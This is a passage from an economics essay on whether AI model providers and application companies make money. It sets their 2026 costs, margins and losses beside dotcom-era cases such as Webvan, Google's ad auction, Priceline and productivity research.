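A model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, on average slightly shorter than an English word. For each token, the chips must read the model's weights, the numbers set by training, from memory. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, explains that this makes writing text expensive, while processing a customer's text is comparatively cheap. Providers reduce the cost by answering many customers at once, so they all share one reading of the weights. A computer serving fewer customers than it could therefore costs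 more per answer, just as Webvan's half-empty warehouses cost more per order. PitchBook also notes that a price cut may reflect better use of the computers or may be a subsidy, and buyers can't tell which from the price list.

Anthropic's prospectus gave outsiders a much better view of these costs. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion. That cost had risen 135% in a year, while revenue had grown about fourteenfold. Anthropic therefore spent about 15 cents to serve each dollar of revenue, down from almost 90 cents a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 85%.

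A full calculation of contribution would also subtract any commission on sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These sales made up 48% of first-half revenue (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*). The 85% is also an average, and Anthropic may lose money on its heaviest-using subscribers. But the omitted costs would have to be very large to make the average contribution negative.

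### Anthropic's revenue and losses

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about thirteen times its revenue in the same months of 2025. Its net loss was $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's shares rose in value, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

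The operating loss, which leaves out such items, was $1.26 billion. The table gives the quarterly figures. The computing figures for the first two quarters are calculated from Sacra's totals and ratios.

| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
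| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to two items (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than the same capacity under a long contract. It also recorded $2 billion of charges, paid in shares or other non-cash forms, for matching its employees' donations.

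The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls Anthropic profitable, citing its positive cash flow in the first half of the year and the $131 billion it still had of the $141 billion it had raised. Cash flow stayed positive in the third quarter and reached $6.6 billion for the nine months. But cash flow leaves out employees' pay in shares, which is a real cost to the other shareholders. With that pay counted, Anthropic was close to breaking even.

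### Whether training is a fixed cost

The computing costs in the table include both answering customers and developing new models. If training is a fixed cost, like a warehouse, a provider can train a model once and earn an 85% margin for years. If training is a recurring cost, like a grocer's stock, the provider has to subtract it from revenue every period. After all computing costs, Anthropic had about 52% of its revenue left in the second quarter and about 42% in the third. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026) used computing data to estimate Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. The gap between 44% and 85% shows how much the margin depends on which costs an analyst counts.

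In a 2025 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for judging each model separately. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train in one year and earns $200 million the next, while its successor costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 billion the year after. Each model earns twice what it cost, but in the second year the company takes in $200 million and spends $1 billion, for a loss of $800 million. On this view, a company whose models are all good investments will still report losses while each model costs ten times as much as the last.

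The objection is that a provider has to keep making these investments to keep up with its rivals. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September produced more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which suggests that a model needs replacing much sooner than a warehouse does. Some customers may have moved to the newer models simply because they were available, and might otherwise have kept using Anthropic's older ones. But competitors also release new models, so Anthropic would probably have lost some of that revenue to them if it had released none of its own.

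A provider that grows can still spread the cost of training over more customers, which a grocer can't do with the cost of its stock. In early 2025 Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing, including training, for each dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. In the third quarter this rose to about 58 cents. Training is best treated as a recurring cost that doesn't depend on sales, and a provider can outgrow it if revenue rises faster than the cost of staying competitive.

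### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so the best figures come from documents it gave investors. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on them, and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) summarises that report. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, not counting $2.6 billion of pay in shares. It therefore lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter. By a similar measure, which also excludes charitable donations, Anthropic earned 15 cents on each dollar of revenue.

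OpenAI's revenue rose by about $3.3 billion between the two quarters, and its costs rose by about $4.1 billion. If all the extra cost came from serving customers, OpenAI lost money on the added sales, like the unlucky grocer. If it came from training, OpenAI might earn a good margin on each sale while spending heavily on research. The totals don't separate the two kinds of cost, so they don't show whether OpenAI makes money on each sale.

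Free users probably explain part of the difference between the companies. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI said that month its advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, which is at most about $1 per user. Advertising in ChatGPT was only a few months old, and some free users later subscribe, so OpenAI could reasonably count the cost of answering free users as marketing. That cost would then belong in the customer calculation, beside the $200 of advertising.

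### Paying for capacity before customers arrive

Anthropic has committed to spending about $900.9 billion on computing power and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. These figures are from its final prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). About half of the total is due before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's commitments.

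Customers have promised much less in return. At the end of September they had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases, according to Sacra. Kahn notes that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who agree to spend a fixed minimum over several years.

Webvan also signed for capacity long before it had the orders to fill it, but it did so within weeks of opening, and its first warehouse never filled. Anthropic, by contrast, was short of computing power in the third quarter and paid extra for about half of what it used. Long contracts should lower its cost per answer if demand continues, but they would also commit it for years to a cost it could otherwise have reduced within months. At the end of September, before its share offering, Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available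 credit. That could cover a bad year or two, but not the whole sum without much higher sales.

Customers' past spending is a poor guide to whether those sales will come. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the same group of customers now spends about nine times as much as it did a year earlier. But many of these customers started small, as Lorica points out, and no customer can keep multiplying its spending at that rate. The figure also combines customers who left with customers who spent more, so it does not show how many left.

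### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Revenue did not collapse as prices fell, because customers bought better models and gave them longer tasks.

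Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes, according to Sacra. A 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs the customer 1.4 cents. A coding agent that reads 1.5 million tokens over many steps and writes 50,000 costs $7, or 500 times as much, before discounts for text that the model reads repeatedly. If prices fell by 90%, the agent's task would still bring in 50 times as much revenue as the question does at current prices.

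At Anthropic, rising use has so far added more revenue than price cuts have removed. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. But growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and OpenAI was cutting its own prices to attract developers. Higher use also raises costs, so it increases profit only if each token still sells for more than it costs to produce.

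Whether a sale earns money also depends on how the customer pays. In the first nine months of 2026, about 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. A customer charged by usage pays about twice as much when a task doubles in length. A subscriber still pays the same $20 or $200 a month, up to a usage limit, and Anthropic bears the extra cost.

### What application companies have left

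The subscriber problem is worse for an application company, because it pays a model provider for each token and often charges its own customers a flat fee. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, charged $10 a month for its coding assistant early that year and lost more than $20 a month on the average user. The most enthusiastic users, whom a seller of ordinary software would be glad to have, cost GitHub the most, some as much as $80 a month.

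Gross margins at AI startups varied widely in 2025. Bessemer Venture Partners found that the fastest-growing group it studied had margins of about 25%, while a steadier group had about 60%. Established software companies often have 75% or more. On a $100 sale, a company with a 25% margin has $25 left to pay for salespeople, programmers and other expenses. If it spends $500 to win a customer who pays $100 a month, it needs 20 months to recover the $500, compared with less than seven at a 75% margin.

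These figures come from one investor's selection of startups and are more than a year old. Token prices have fallen since, but agents use many more tokens. Application companies can charge by use or send easy requests to a cheaper model. They can also build on open-weight models. The coding tool Cursor's Composer 2.5 model, for example, is based on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For the company answering dentists' phones, a low margin would be less worrying if it came from a few unusually long calls, which the company could charge for separately, than if the company lost money on ordinary bookings.

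## Who keeps the profit from a useful technology

A company can profit from each sale and still lose that profit once competitors copy what made it possible. Suppose bookkeeping firms charge $10 to process an invoice, and the work costs them $10, including an ordinary return for their owners. One firm then finds cheap software that cuts the cost to $4. It can charge $9.50, win customers from the others and make an extra $5.50 on each invoice. A year or two later, every rival has the same software, and the firms undercut each other until the price approaches $4. The software still saves $6 on each invoice, but customers now keep nearly all of it.

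If only one company sold the software, however, it could charge $5 an invoice and leave $1 for the bookkeepers and their customers. If several companies sold similar software, they would undercut one another too. Software companies, bookkeepers and customers all compete for the $6, and the group whose members have the fewest rivals usually gets most of it.

Customers usually gain the most from a useful technology. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created in the American economy between 1948 and 2001. That is an average, so a few companies could still become very rich.

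### Porter's forecast for the internet

Michael Porter of Harvard Business School applied this reasoning to the internet in *Strategy and the Internet* (2001), published while dotcoms were closing. Porter expected the internet to make many industries more efficient but less profitable. Buyers could compare prices easily, and new sellers no longer needed a shop or a sales force. Sellers in distant towns became competitors, and they could copy most of what a rival's website did. Online businesses also tended to have high fixed costs and low costs per sale, which tempts companies to cut prices to sell more.

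Car sales were one of Porter's examples. A buyer who knew the wholesale price and had quotes from several towns could bargain harder, and an online dealer also had no showroom to set it apart. Fiona Scott Morton, Florian Zettelmeyer and Jorge Silva-Risso later found that customers of the referral site Autobytel paid about 2% less than other buyers. That saving is modest for the buyer, but it could be a large share of the dealer's profit, because a dealer may keep only a few percent of a new car's price.

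American newspapers' revenue from classified advertisements fell from almost $20 billion in 2000 to less than $5 billion in 2012. Craigslist, a website where people could post most advertisements for free, took much of this business but made little money from it. Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimated that its users saved $5 billion between 2000 and 2007.

Porter's forecast fits the most successful internet companies less well. Wiglaf Journal's *How the Internet Can Jeopardize Competitive Advantage* (2006) judged that his argument had become even more important since 2001, but Google made a profit of $3.1 billion in 2006. The forecast is hard to disprove because it concerned the average competitor in an industry, and Porter allowed for exceptions, naming eBay as one. American company profits have been a larger share of the economy in most years since 2005 than they were in the 1990s, so the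 internet did not prevent profits from rising overall, though it clearly reduced them in some industries.

### How Google kept the money from search advertising

GoTo.com, later called Overture, began auctioning places in search results in 1998. The highest bidder appeared first. A florist might bid 50 cents for the word "roses" and pay only when somebody clicked. Most of these searches took place on other companies' websites, such as Yahoo and MSN. By 2002 Overture was paying those sites more than half of its revenue, because it needed their visitors and the sites could get advertisements from Google instead.

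Google adopted a similar auction in February 2002 but ranked advertisements by the bid multiplied by the share of people who clicked. Suppose one florist bids $1.00 a click and 1% of people click on its advertisement, while a second bids 60 cents and 3% click. Overture would put the first florist on top. Google would put the second on top, because 1,000 showings would bring in up to $18 from the second florist and $10 from the first. Google would then charge the second florist only enough to stay ahead, about 34 cents a click. Google would still earn slightly more than it would from the first florist, and users would see an advertisement they were more likely to want.

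Rivals could copy this formula, and Yahoo introduced its own version in 2007, but Google's audience was harder to copy. Many advertisers bought from both companies, but leaving Google meant giving up the customers who searched there.

The auction also gave Google most of the gain, because florists bid against one another for the top place. If a florist makes $20 on an order and one click in ten leads to an order, a click is worth up to $2, and florists will bid towards that amount. The bookkeepers competed by cutting their prices, so most of the value went to their customers.

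Google had to share some of this money to keep its audience. In 2022 it paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in Apple's web browser. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had used such contracts to illegally maintain a monopoly, so a better product alone can't explain its profits after the early years.

### Priceline's groceries and Booking.com's hotels

Priceline began by letting travellers name a price for a flight. An airline earns nothing from a seat left empty at take-off, so it might accept $150 for a seat it normally sold for $400. Priceline hid the airline's name and the flight time until the customer had paid, so business travellers, who cared about both, kept paying the full fare.

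In 1999 Priceline's founder, Jay Walker, extended Priceline's bidding method to groceries, and later petrol, through a separate company called WebHouse Club. The method had been profitable only where the seller's goods were about to become worthless, but a jar of peanut butter that doesn't sell today can be sold next week. Most manufacturers had little reason to accept low offers, so WebHouse paid for many of the discounts itself. It closed in October 2000 after investors had put in more than $350 million.

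Priceline moved into a larger business by buying the British company Active Hotels for $161 million in 2004 and the Dutch company Bookings for $133 million in 2005, which it combined as Booking.com. Hotels paid nothing upfront and owed a commission, often around 15%, only after a guest had stayed. Many European hotels were small and independent, and a family hotel in Lisbon had no other cheap way to reach travellers in Seoul. As on eBay, more hotels attracted more travellers, who attracted more hotels. Family hotels could not bargain for a lower commission the way large chains with their own websites and loyalty schemes could.

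The company, now called Booking Holdings, made a profit of $5.9 billion in 2024. It also spent about $7.3 billion on marketing that year, much of it on search advertising. Booking.com had a strong position with small hotels but still had to bid against rivals to reach travellers who started their search on Google.

### Established companies that added the internet

Porter thought established companies were often best placed to profit, because they could combine the internet with what they already did well. Tesco, for example, filled online grocery orders from its existing shops. In January 1998, the broker Charles Schwab offered all its customers online share trades for $29.95, along with help by telephone and in branches. The lower price reduced commissions at first, but Schwab attracted enough new customers to make up for it.

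But competitors kept cutting their prices, and in October 2019 Schwab stopped charging commission on American shares. Its main rivals followed within days. Customers had gained the whole saving from cheaper trading, as the bookkeepers' clients did. Schwab stayed profitable because more than half of its revenue now came from interest, much of it earned on cash customers left in their accounts.

Porter also warned against handing an important activity to a partner. A month after the article appeared, the bookshop chain Borders agreed to let Amazon run its website. Borders did not sell books through its own site again until 2008, and it went bankrupt in 2011. The agreement was one cause of the bankruptcy, along with heavy debts and too many shops.

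### Patents and survival

A patent can stop rivals from copying an idea, and a 1998 US court ruling made it much easier to patent a way of doing business. *Patents and the Survival of Internet-related IPOs* (Cockburn and Wagner, 2007) reports that Priceline sued Microsoft and Expedia over its patents and received an undisclosed payment. Amazon had less success with its patent on one-click buying. In December 1999 a court ordered Barnes & Noble to stop using a similar button, but an appeals court lifted the order in February 2001 because the patent might be invalid.

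To see whether patents helped more generally, Cockburn and Wagner followed 356 internet and software companies that listed on the Nasdaq between February 1998 and August 2001. By March 2005, 131 were still trading, 136 had left the exchange because they merged or were bought, and 89 had left because they failed. Only 42% of the companies had applied for any patent. At any given time, those that had applied were about a third less likely to leave the exchange than those that hadn't, after the researchers allowed for age, sales, cash, venture backing and the level of the market when they listed.

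Patents may not have caused this difference. A company with good engineers is more likely both to invent something and to survive. Each extra patent application was linked to a lower chance of a merger but not to a lower chance of failure, which is odd if patents protect companies from competitors. A merger can also be a good result for shareholders, even though it counts here as leaving the exchange.

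Patents on business methods had no clear link with survival. This fits what happened at Priceline and Amazon, where a patent brought some money or a temporary advantage but did not secure a market. The evidence is limited, however, because only 17 companies held the 137 applications classed mainly as business methods, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Overture also had a patent on bidding for search positions. In 2004 Google gave Yahoo, which by then owned Overture, 2.7 million shares to settle a lawsuit over the patent and a separate dispute. The shares were worth about $230 million at Google's IPO price. That was a good return on a patent but a small part of what Google later earned from search.

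### Who earned profits from AI in 2026

A payment for AI often passes from an application company to a model provider, then to a cloud company and a chipmaker. The table gives one or two examples of each. The measures and dates differ, so only large gaps between the figures are meaningful.

| Layer | Company | Profit or loss per $100 of revenue | Period and measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | $67 | August to October 2026, operating profit |
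| Cloud | Amazon's cloud division | $37 | 2024, operating profit, including much business unrelated to AI |
| Models | Anthropic | −$3 | Third quarter of 2026, operating loss |
| Models | OpenAI | −$109 | Third quarter of 2026, operating loss before pay in shares |
| Applications | Cursor | −$23 | November 2025 to January 2026, before salaries and most other expenses |

Nvidia reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year. It can charge high prices because buyers have few alternatives, though Google and Amazon design their own chips and Anthropic uses chips from both. Nvidia's suppliers and customers also have less bargaining power while chips are scarce. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data centre sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so a few large customers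 could reduce its profit by buying less.

Porter warned in 2001 that sellers of internet technology could prosper for a time whether or not their customers profited from using it. Cisco, which made network equipment, earned $2.7 billion in the year to July 2000 and lost $1 billion the following year. Nvidia's profit is therefore good evidence that companies are spending on AI, but weak evidence that they profit from that spending.

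Cloud companies may be safer than Nvidia. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, argued in Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) that if AI progress slowed, cloud companies could stop building data centres and keep earning money from the ones they already had. Nvidia would lose their orders. The argument holds only if customers keep renting the computers at good prices.

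Model providers' sales are growing fast, but much of the money goes to their computing suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of businesses spending more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. About 70% of the large computing contracts in Anthropic's October filing, by value, could not be cancelled, so the company would still have to pay those suppliers if its customers left.

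Businesses that use AI are in the same position as the bookkeepers. If every firm can rent the same assistant, clients will eventually expect lower fees. A firm can keep more of the saving if it uses AI to do something its rivals can't, or if its clients rarely compare prices. Weak profits among these businesses would not prove that AI was useless, because their customers may have received the gain.

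### What open-weight models do to prices

Any company with suitable computers can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, usually without having paid to train it. These sellers offer the same product, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. A provider with a closed model can then charge extra only for being better or more convenient.

When DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. In June, OpenAI cut the price of o3, a newer model, by 80%. DeepSeek probably contributed to that cut, but competition from Google and cheaper ways of running the model may have too.

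A better model can still be worth a higher price. Suppose a coding task costs $7 on a leading closed model and $1 on an open-weight one, and each failure takes up half an hour of a programmer's time, worth $40. If the cheaper model fails on 20 more tasks in every 100, those failures cost an average of $8 per task, which is more than the $6 saved. If it fails on only 10 more, they cost $4 per task and the cheaper model is the better buy. Anthropic's gross margin of about 85% in the first half of 2026 suggests that many customers still thought the better model was worth the extra money. That margin would be harder to sustain if open-weight models caught up on the tasks those customers care about.

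If cheaper models lead people to use far more AI, the companies that sell chips and computing power may earn more. That gives Nvidia a reason to encourage open-weight models, and in November it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them.

### Cursor, a customer of its competitors

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, grew by selling other companies' models. Its users could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers liked it partly for this neutrality, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). But in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI began selling their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

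A supplier that competes with its customer can charge prices the customer can't match. Suppose a programmer uses $400 of tokens a month at list prices. If Cursor pays Anthropic the list price and charges the programmer $200, it loses $200. Anthropic could charge the same $200 for Claude Code and spend only about $60, since its running costs are roughly 15 cents for each dollar of tokens. A bulk discount would narrow Cursor's disadvantage but probably not remove it.

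The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that Cursor's gross margin was −23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, and that Cursor counted some inference costs as marketing. Counting them this way raises the gross margin without changing the total loss. Newcomer, a technology newsletter, traced the worst losses to individual subscribers who used the product heavily. Large companies were better customers because they paid partly by use. In *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, Ding cites people close to Cursor who say its margin had been slightly positive until its suppliers cut their own prices.

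Cursor responded by building its own model, Composer, on one of Moonshot's open-weight models, though it says more than 85% of the work behind Composer 2.5 is its own, according to Amplifying, which tracks coding tools. By April 2026 Cursor had a slightly positive gross margin, which Sacra attributes to Composer and to sending requests to cheaper models. Open-weight models had reduced Cursor's dependence on its competitors, but it still lacked the computing power to train a leading model.

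SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had plenty of computing power but was losing users. The investor Tunguz notes that weekly use of xAI's models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, fell 90% between the autumn of 2025 and April 2026. That month SpaceX bought an option to acquire Cursor for $60 billion or, if it declined, pay $10 billion for their joint work. It completed the purchase on 14 August, paying in its own shares. By the end of September Cursor had added $608 million to SpaceX's revenue, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a pace of about $4.6 billion a year.

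Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new ones before then. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said that Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that the decision also weakened a competitor to Codex. In June 2025, Anthropic had similarly cut the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to its models after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf.

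OpenAI later extended the deadline without giving a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Cursor took its new name around the start of December and still offers models from Anthropic and Google. Its former owners did very well from a company that had barely begun to cover its direct costs. The return to SpaceX's shareholders depends on future profits that Cursor had not come close to earning by itself.

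### Whether an application company can protect itself

Cursor's sale is some evidence that customer data can protect an application company. PitchBook argues that SpaceX was paying for Cursor's model, its customers and the data they produce. When a programmer accepts one suggested change and rewrites another, Cursor gets information that a company without users can't, and it can use that information to train a cheaper model for the same work. But Anthropic and OpenAI collect similar information through their own coding agents. Data that a company's suppliers can't gather, such as records of which insurance claims a particular group of hospitals had to resubmit, protects the company better.

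Connecting an AI product to a customer's payroll, records and approval rules also makes it harder to replace, but competitors have a strong reason to make switching easier. Grok Build, for example, can import a user's Claude Code settings and continue work begun in Claude Code or Codex, 凤凰网 reports. Application companies also risk depending on the owner of the system they connect to. Several startups sell AI that writes doctors' notes into Epic Systems' records software, which many American hospitals use. In August 2025 Epic announced its own note-writing tool. Hospitals find Epic hard to replace, so the connection may protect Epic more than it protects the startups.

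Regulatory approval is harder to copy quickly. A company that sells software to detect strokes on brain scans generally needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and so does a rival that rents the same model. This protection is limited because a later product can often get clearance by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Approval also doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay. In 2017, Pear Therapeutics won the first FDA authorisation for an app to treat addiction, but it filed for bankruptcy in 2023 after too few insurers agreed to cover its products.

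## What a business must change before a technology pays

Software that could cut a company's costs may save it nothing until the company changes how it works. Economists call spending on those changes complementary investment, which includes training staff, correcting data, buying other software and reorganising work.

Suppose a maker of office furniture paid $20,000 in 1999 to add an order form to its website. A clerk received each order by email and typed it into the warehouse's computer, as with faxed orders, so the form saved almost no work. To save the clerk's time, the company had to connect the form to its stock records, correct years of wrong product codes, and decide which discounts customers could get without a manager's approval. These changes might have cost $300,000 and taken two years. During that time, a survey would have counted the company as an internet user, but the company's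 accounts would have shown only costs.

Employees' habits can also cancel out a technology's benefits. In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe "MacroMed", a maker of medical products that bought machines able to switch quickly between products. Switching had been slow on the old machines, so workers had learned to avoid stopping a run. They did the same on the new ones, and the company got little of the variety it had paid for. Managers eventually moved the equipment to a new site with hand-picked young employees who had never learned the habit. Productivity there rose so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

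### Basic and advanced use of the internet in 2000

By the end of 2000, about 88% of American workplaces with at least 100 employees used the internet for basic purposes, such as email, browsing and a simple web page. Only 12.6% used it to change how the business ran or to offer a new service, which *Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002) calls enhancement. The figures come from a marketing firm's interviews with 86,879 of these workplaces.

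The researchers attribute the gap to differences in what each kind of use cost the buyer. Email works the same way in a law firm and a sawmill, so both could install it as it was. But each company had to work out how to fit online ordering to its own stock, prices and customers. Economists call this work co-invention. Its cost and benefit varied a great deal between companies, so it was reasonable for many of them to wait.

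The study records what workplaces had installed, not whether they profited from it. It covers a single moment, when most commercial websites were only a few years old. Basic use was probably lower in the smaller workplaces that the study left out.

### Returns to computers over one year and seven

Evidence on profit and output comes from an earlier wave of office computers. In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) followed 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994 and compared each company's growth in computers with its growth in productivity. When they measured growth over one year, computers earned roughly the return expected of any investment of the same cost. The contribution was up to five times as large when they measured growth over five to seven years.

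The return on computers is five times larger in the longer comparison, probably because companies that bought them also spent the following years retraining staff and changing procedures. The larger figure is therefore a return on the computers and the reorganisation together, and a manager who bought only the computers should not expect it.

The pattern could have other causes. A mistake in one year's record of computers distorts a one-year comparison much more than a seven-year one, which would make the short-term return look too small. Well-run companies may also buy more computers and grow faster for unrelated reasons. But the two researchers found more direct evidence in another study, according to AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*. Companies that combined computers with decentralised work, in which employees make more of the decisions, were about 5% more productive than companies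 that did neither. Companies that bought computers but kept their old ways of working could end up worse off than if they had bought none.

### Which industries became more productive in the boom

American output per hour of work grew 2.5% a year from 1995 to 2000, up from 1.4% a year between 1972 and 1995. McKinsey Global Institute's *US Productivity Growth 1995-2000* (2001) disputed a common explanation, that growth sped up because companies had nearly doubled the pace of their investment in information technology (IT). The institute is the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and the economist Robert Solow chaired the project's advisory committee.

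The researchers found that six of the economy's 59 sectors accounted for nearly all of the acceleration: retail, wholesale, share dealing, telecommunications, computer chips and computer manufacturing. The other 53 had also increased their use of IT, but their combined productivity grew only 0.3% a year.

Retail shows how management and competition mattered. In the mid-1990s Wal-Mart was 48% more productive than other general stores because it had very large shops, efficient warehouses, barcode scanning and electronic links to suppliers. As it won customers, its rivals had to copy these methods, and their productivity rose 28% between 1995 and 1999. Wal-Mart's rose about 20%, which would have cut its lead to about 39%. The very large shops needed no new technology, and the scanners helped only because stores also changed how they ordered and moved goods.

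McKinsey Quarterly estimates that online shopping contributed less than 0.01 percentage points to a national gain of more than one point, because it still made up less than 1% of retail sales. Share dealing was the only one of the six sectors where the internet itself made a clear difference. By the end of 1999 customers placed about 40% of their trades online, and the same number of front-line staff could handle ten times as many online trades as traditional ones.

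Hotels and retail banks invested heavily in IT, and their productivity growth slowed. Banks bought an average of two personal computers per employee between 1995 and 1999. Both industries collected large amounts of customer data that they had not yet put to productive use. Some of the spending went on keeping old systems working past the year 2000, which prevented losses without raising productivity.

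The boom explains part of the improvement. About half of the gain in share dealing came from the soaring stock market, and almost half of that in general stores came from customers choosing more expensive goods. Other economists attributed more of the improvement to IT than McKinsey did. Kevin Stiroh, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that productivity growth tended to speed up most in the industries that had invested most in IT. The two findings are compatible if IT helped mainly where competition forced companies to reorganise around it.

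### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make productivity statistics misleading, as Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a company builds a machine for its own use, statisticians count it as output, but they mostly don't count new procedures or training that take the same effort.

Suppose an insurance broker has 100 employees, who each produce $100,000 of services a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers and instead redesign how the firm handles claims. The others carry on as before.

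| Period | Employees serving customers | Measured output | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | $9 million | $90,000 |
| From year 3 | 100 | $11 million | $110,000 |

Measured productivity falls 10% in the first year, even though ten people are making something valuable. If statisticians had counted the new procedures at their cost of $1 million a year, measured output would have stayed at $10 million. In year 3 measured productivity jumps 22%, from $90,000 to $110,000, which overstates the improvement. The gain over the whole period is only 10%, or $1 million a year, and part of that is a return on the $2 million of work that nobody recorded. On a graph, the dip and later rise look roughly like a letter J.

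Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting such hidden investment in computer hardware and software would put American productivity, measured as output relative to both labour and equipment, about 16% above the official level in 2017. They inferred the hidden investment partly from share prices, reasoning that a company worth much more than its buildings and machines must own something else. The estimate therefore depends on how accurately share prices reflect what companies own, and in 2000 they were a poor guide.

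### Whether the J-curve can excuse any failure

A seller of AI could credit the product if profits rise and use this theory to explain away the disappointment if they don't, by saying the customer is still in the dip. The theory is worth taking seriously only if some result could count against it.

If a company has bought AI licences but spent nothing on training or reorganisation, a dip in its performance is not a sign of later gains, because it has built no hidden asset that could produce them. If companies that reorganised around AI still did no better after five to seven years than similar companies that only bought the tools, reorganisation would not have produced the gains with AI that it did with computers. New companies offer a quicker check, because they have no old procedures to replace. They should show gains from AI earlier than established competitors do. If they don't, slow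 reorganisation is a weak explanation for the established companies' lack of gains.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, writing in Arab News (2025), objects that the internet's benefits showed up in the national accounts within a few years, since American productivity growth doubled while the dotcom bubble was still inflating. But McKinsey's research suggests that most of those early gains came from older technology. Wholesalers, for example, automated their warehouses largely with technology from before 1995. These gains are therefore weak evidence that the internet raised productivity quickly.

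Productivity kept growing at 2.6% a year after the crash, but that doesn't settle the matter either. The J-curve would predict this growth if companies were starting to benefit from their 1990s investments. But the McKinsey Global Institute thought the main reason was that fewer sectors were getting worse, possibly because companies had cut costs.

There is some direct evidence that productivity dips when companies adopt AI. Kristina McElheran, Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied American manufacturers using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021. Productivity was about 1.3 percentage points lower at companies that had adopted AI, and older companies lost the most. Early adopters later tended to grow faster. Another method, meant to correct for which companies chose to adopt, estimated a loss of about 60 points, which is hard to believe as a typical result. The AI was mostly older factory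 software, such as systems that inspect parts for defects, so the dip may be a different size for chat assistants and agents.

### Why estimates of AI use differ

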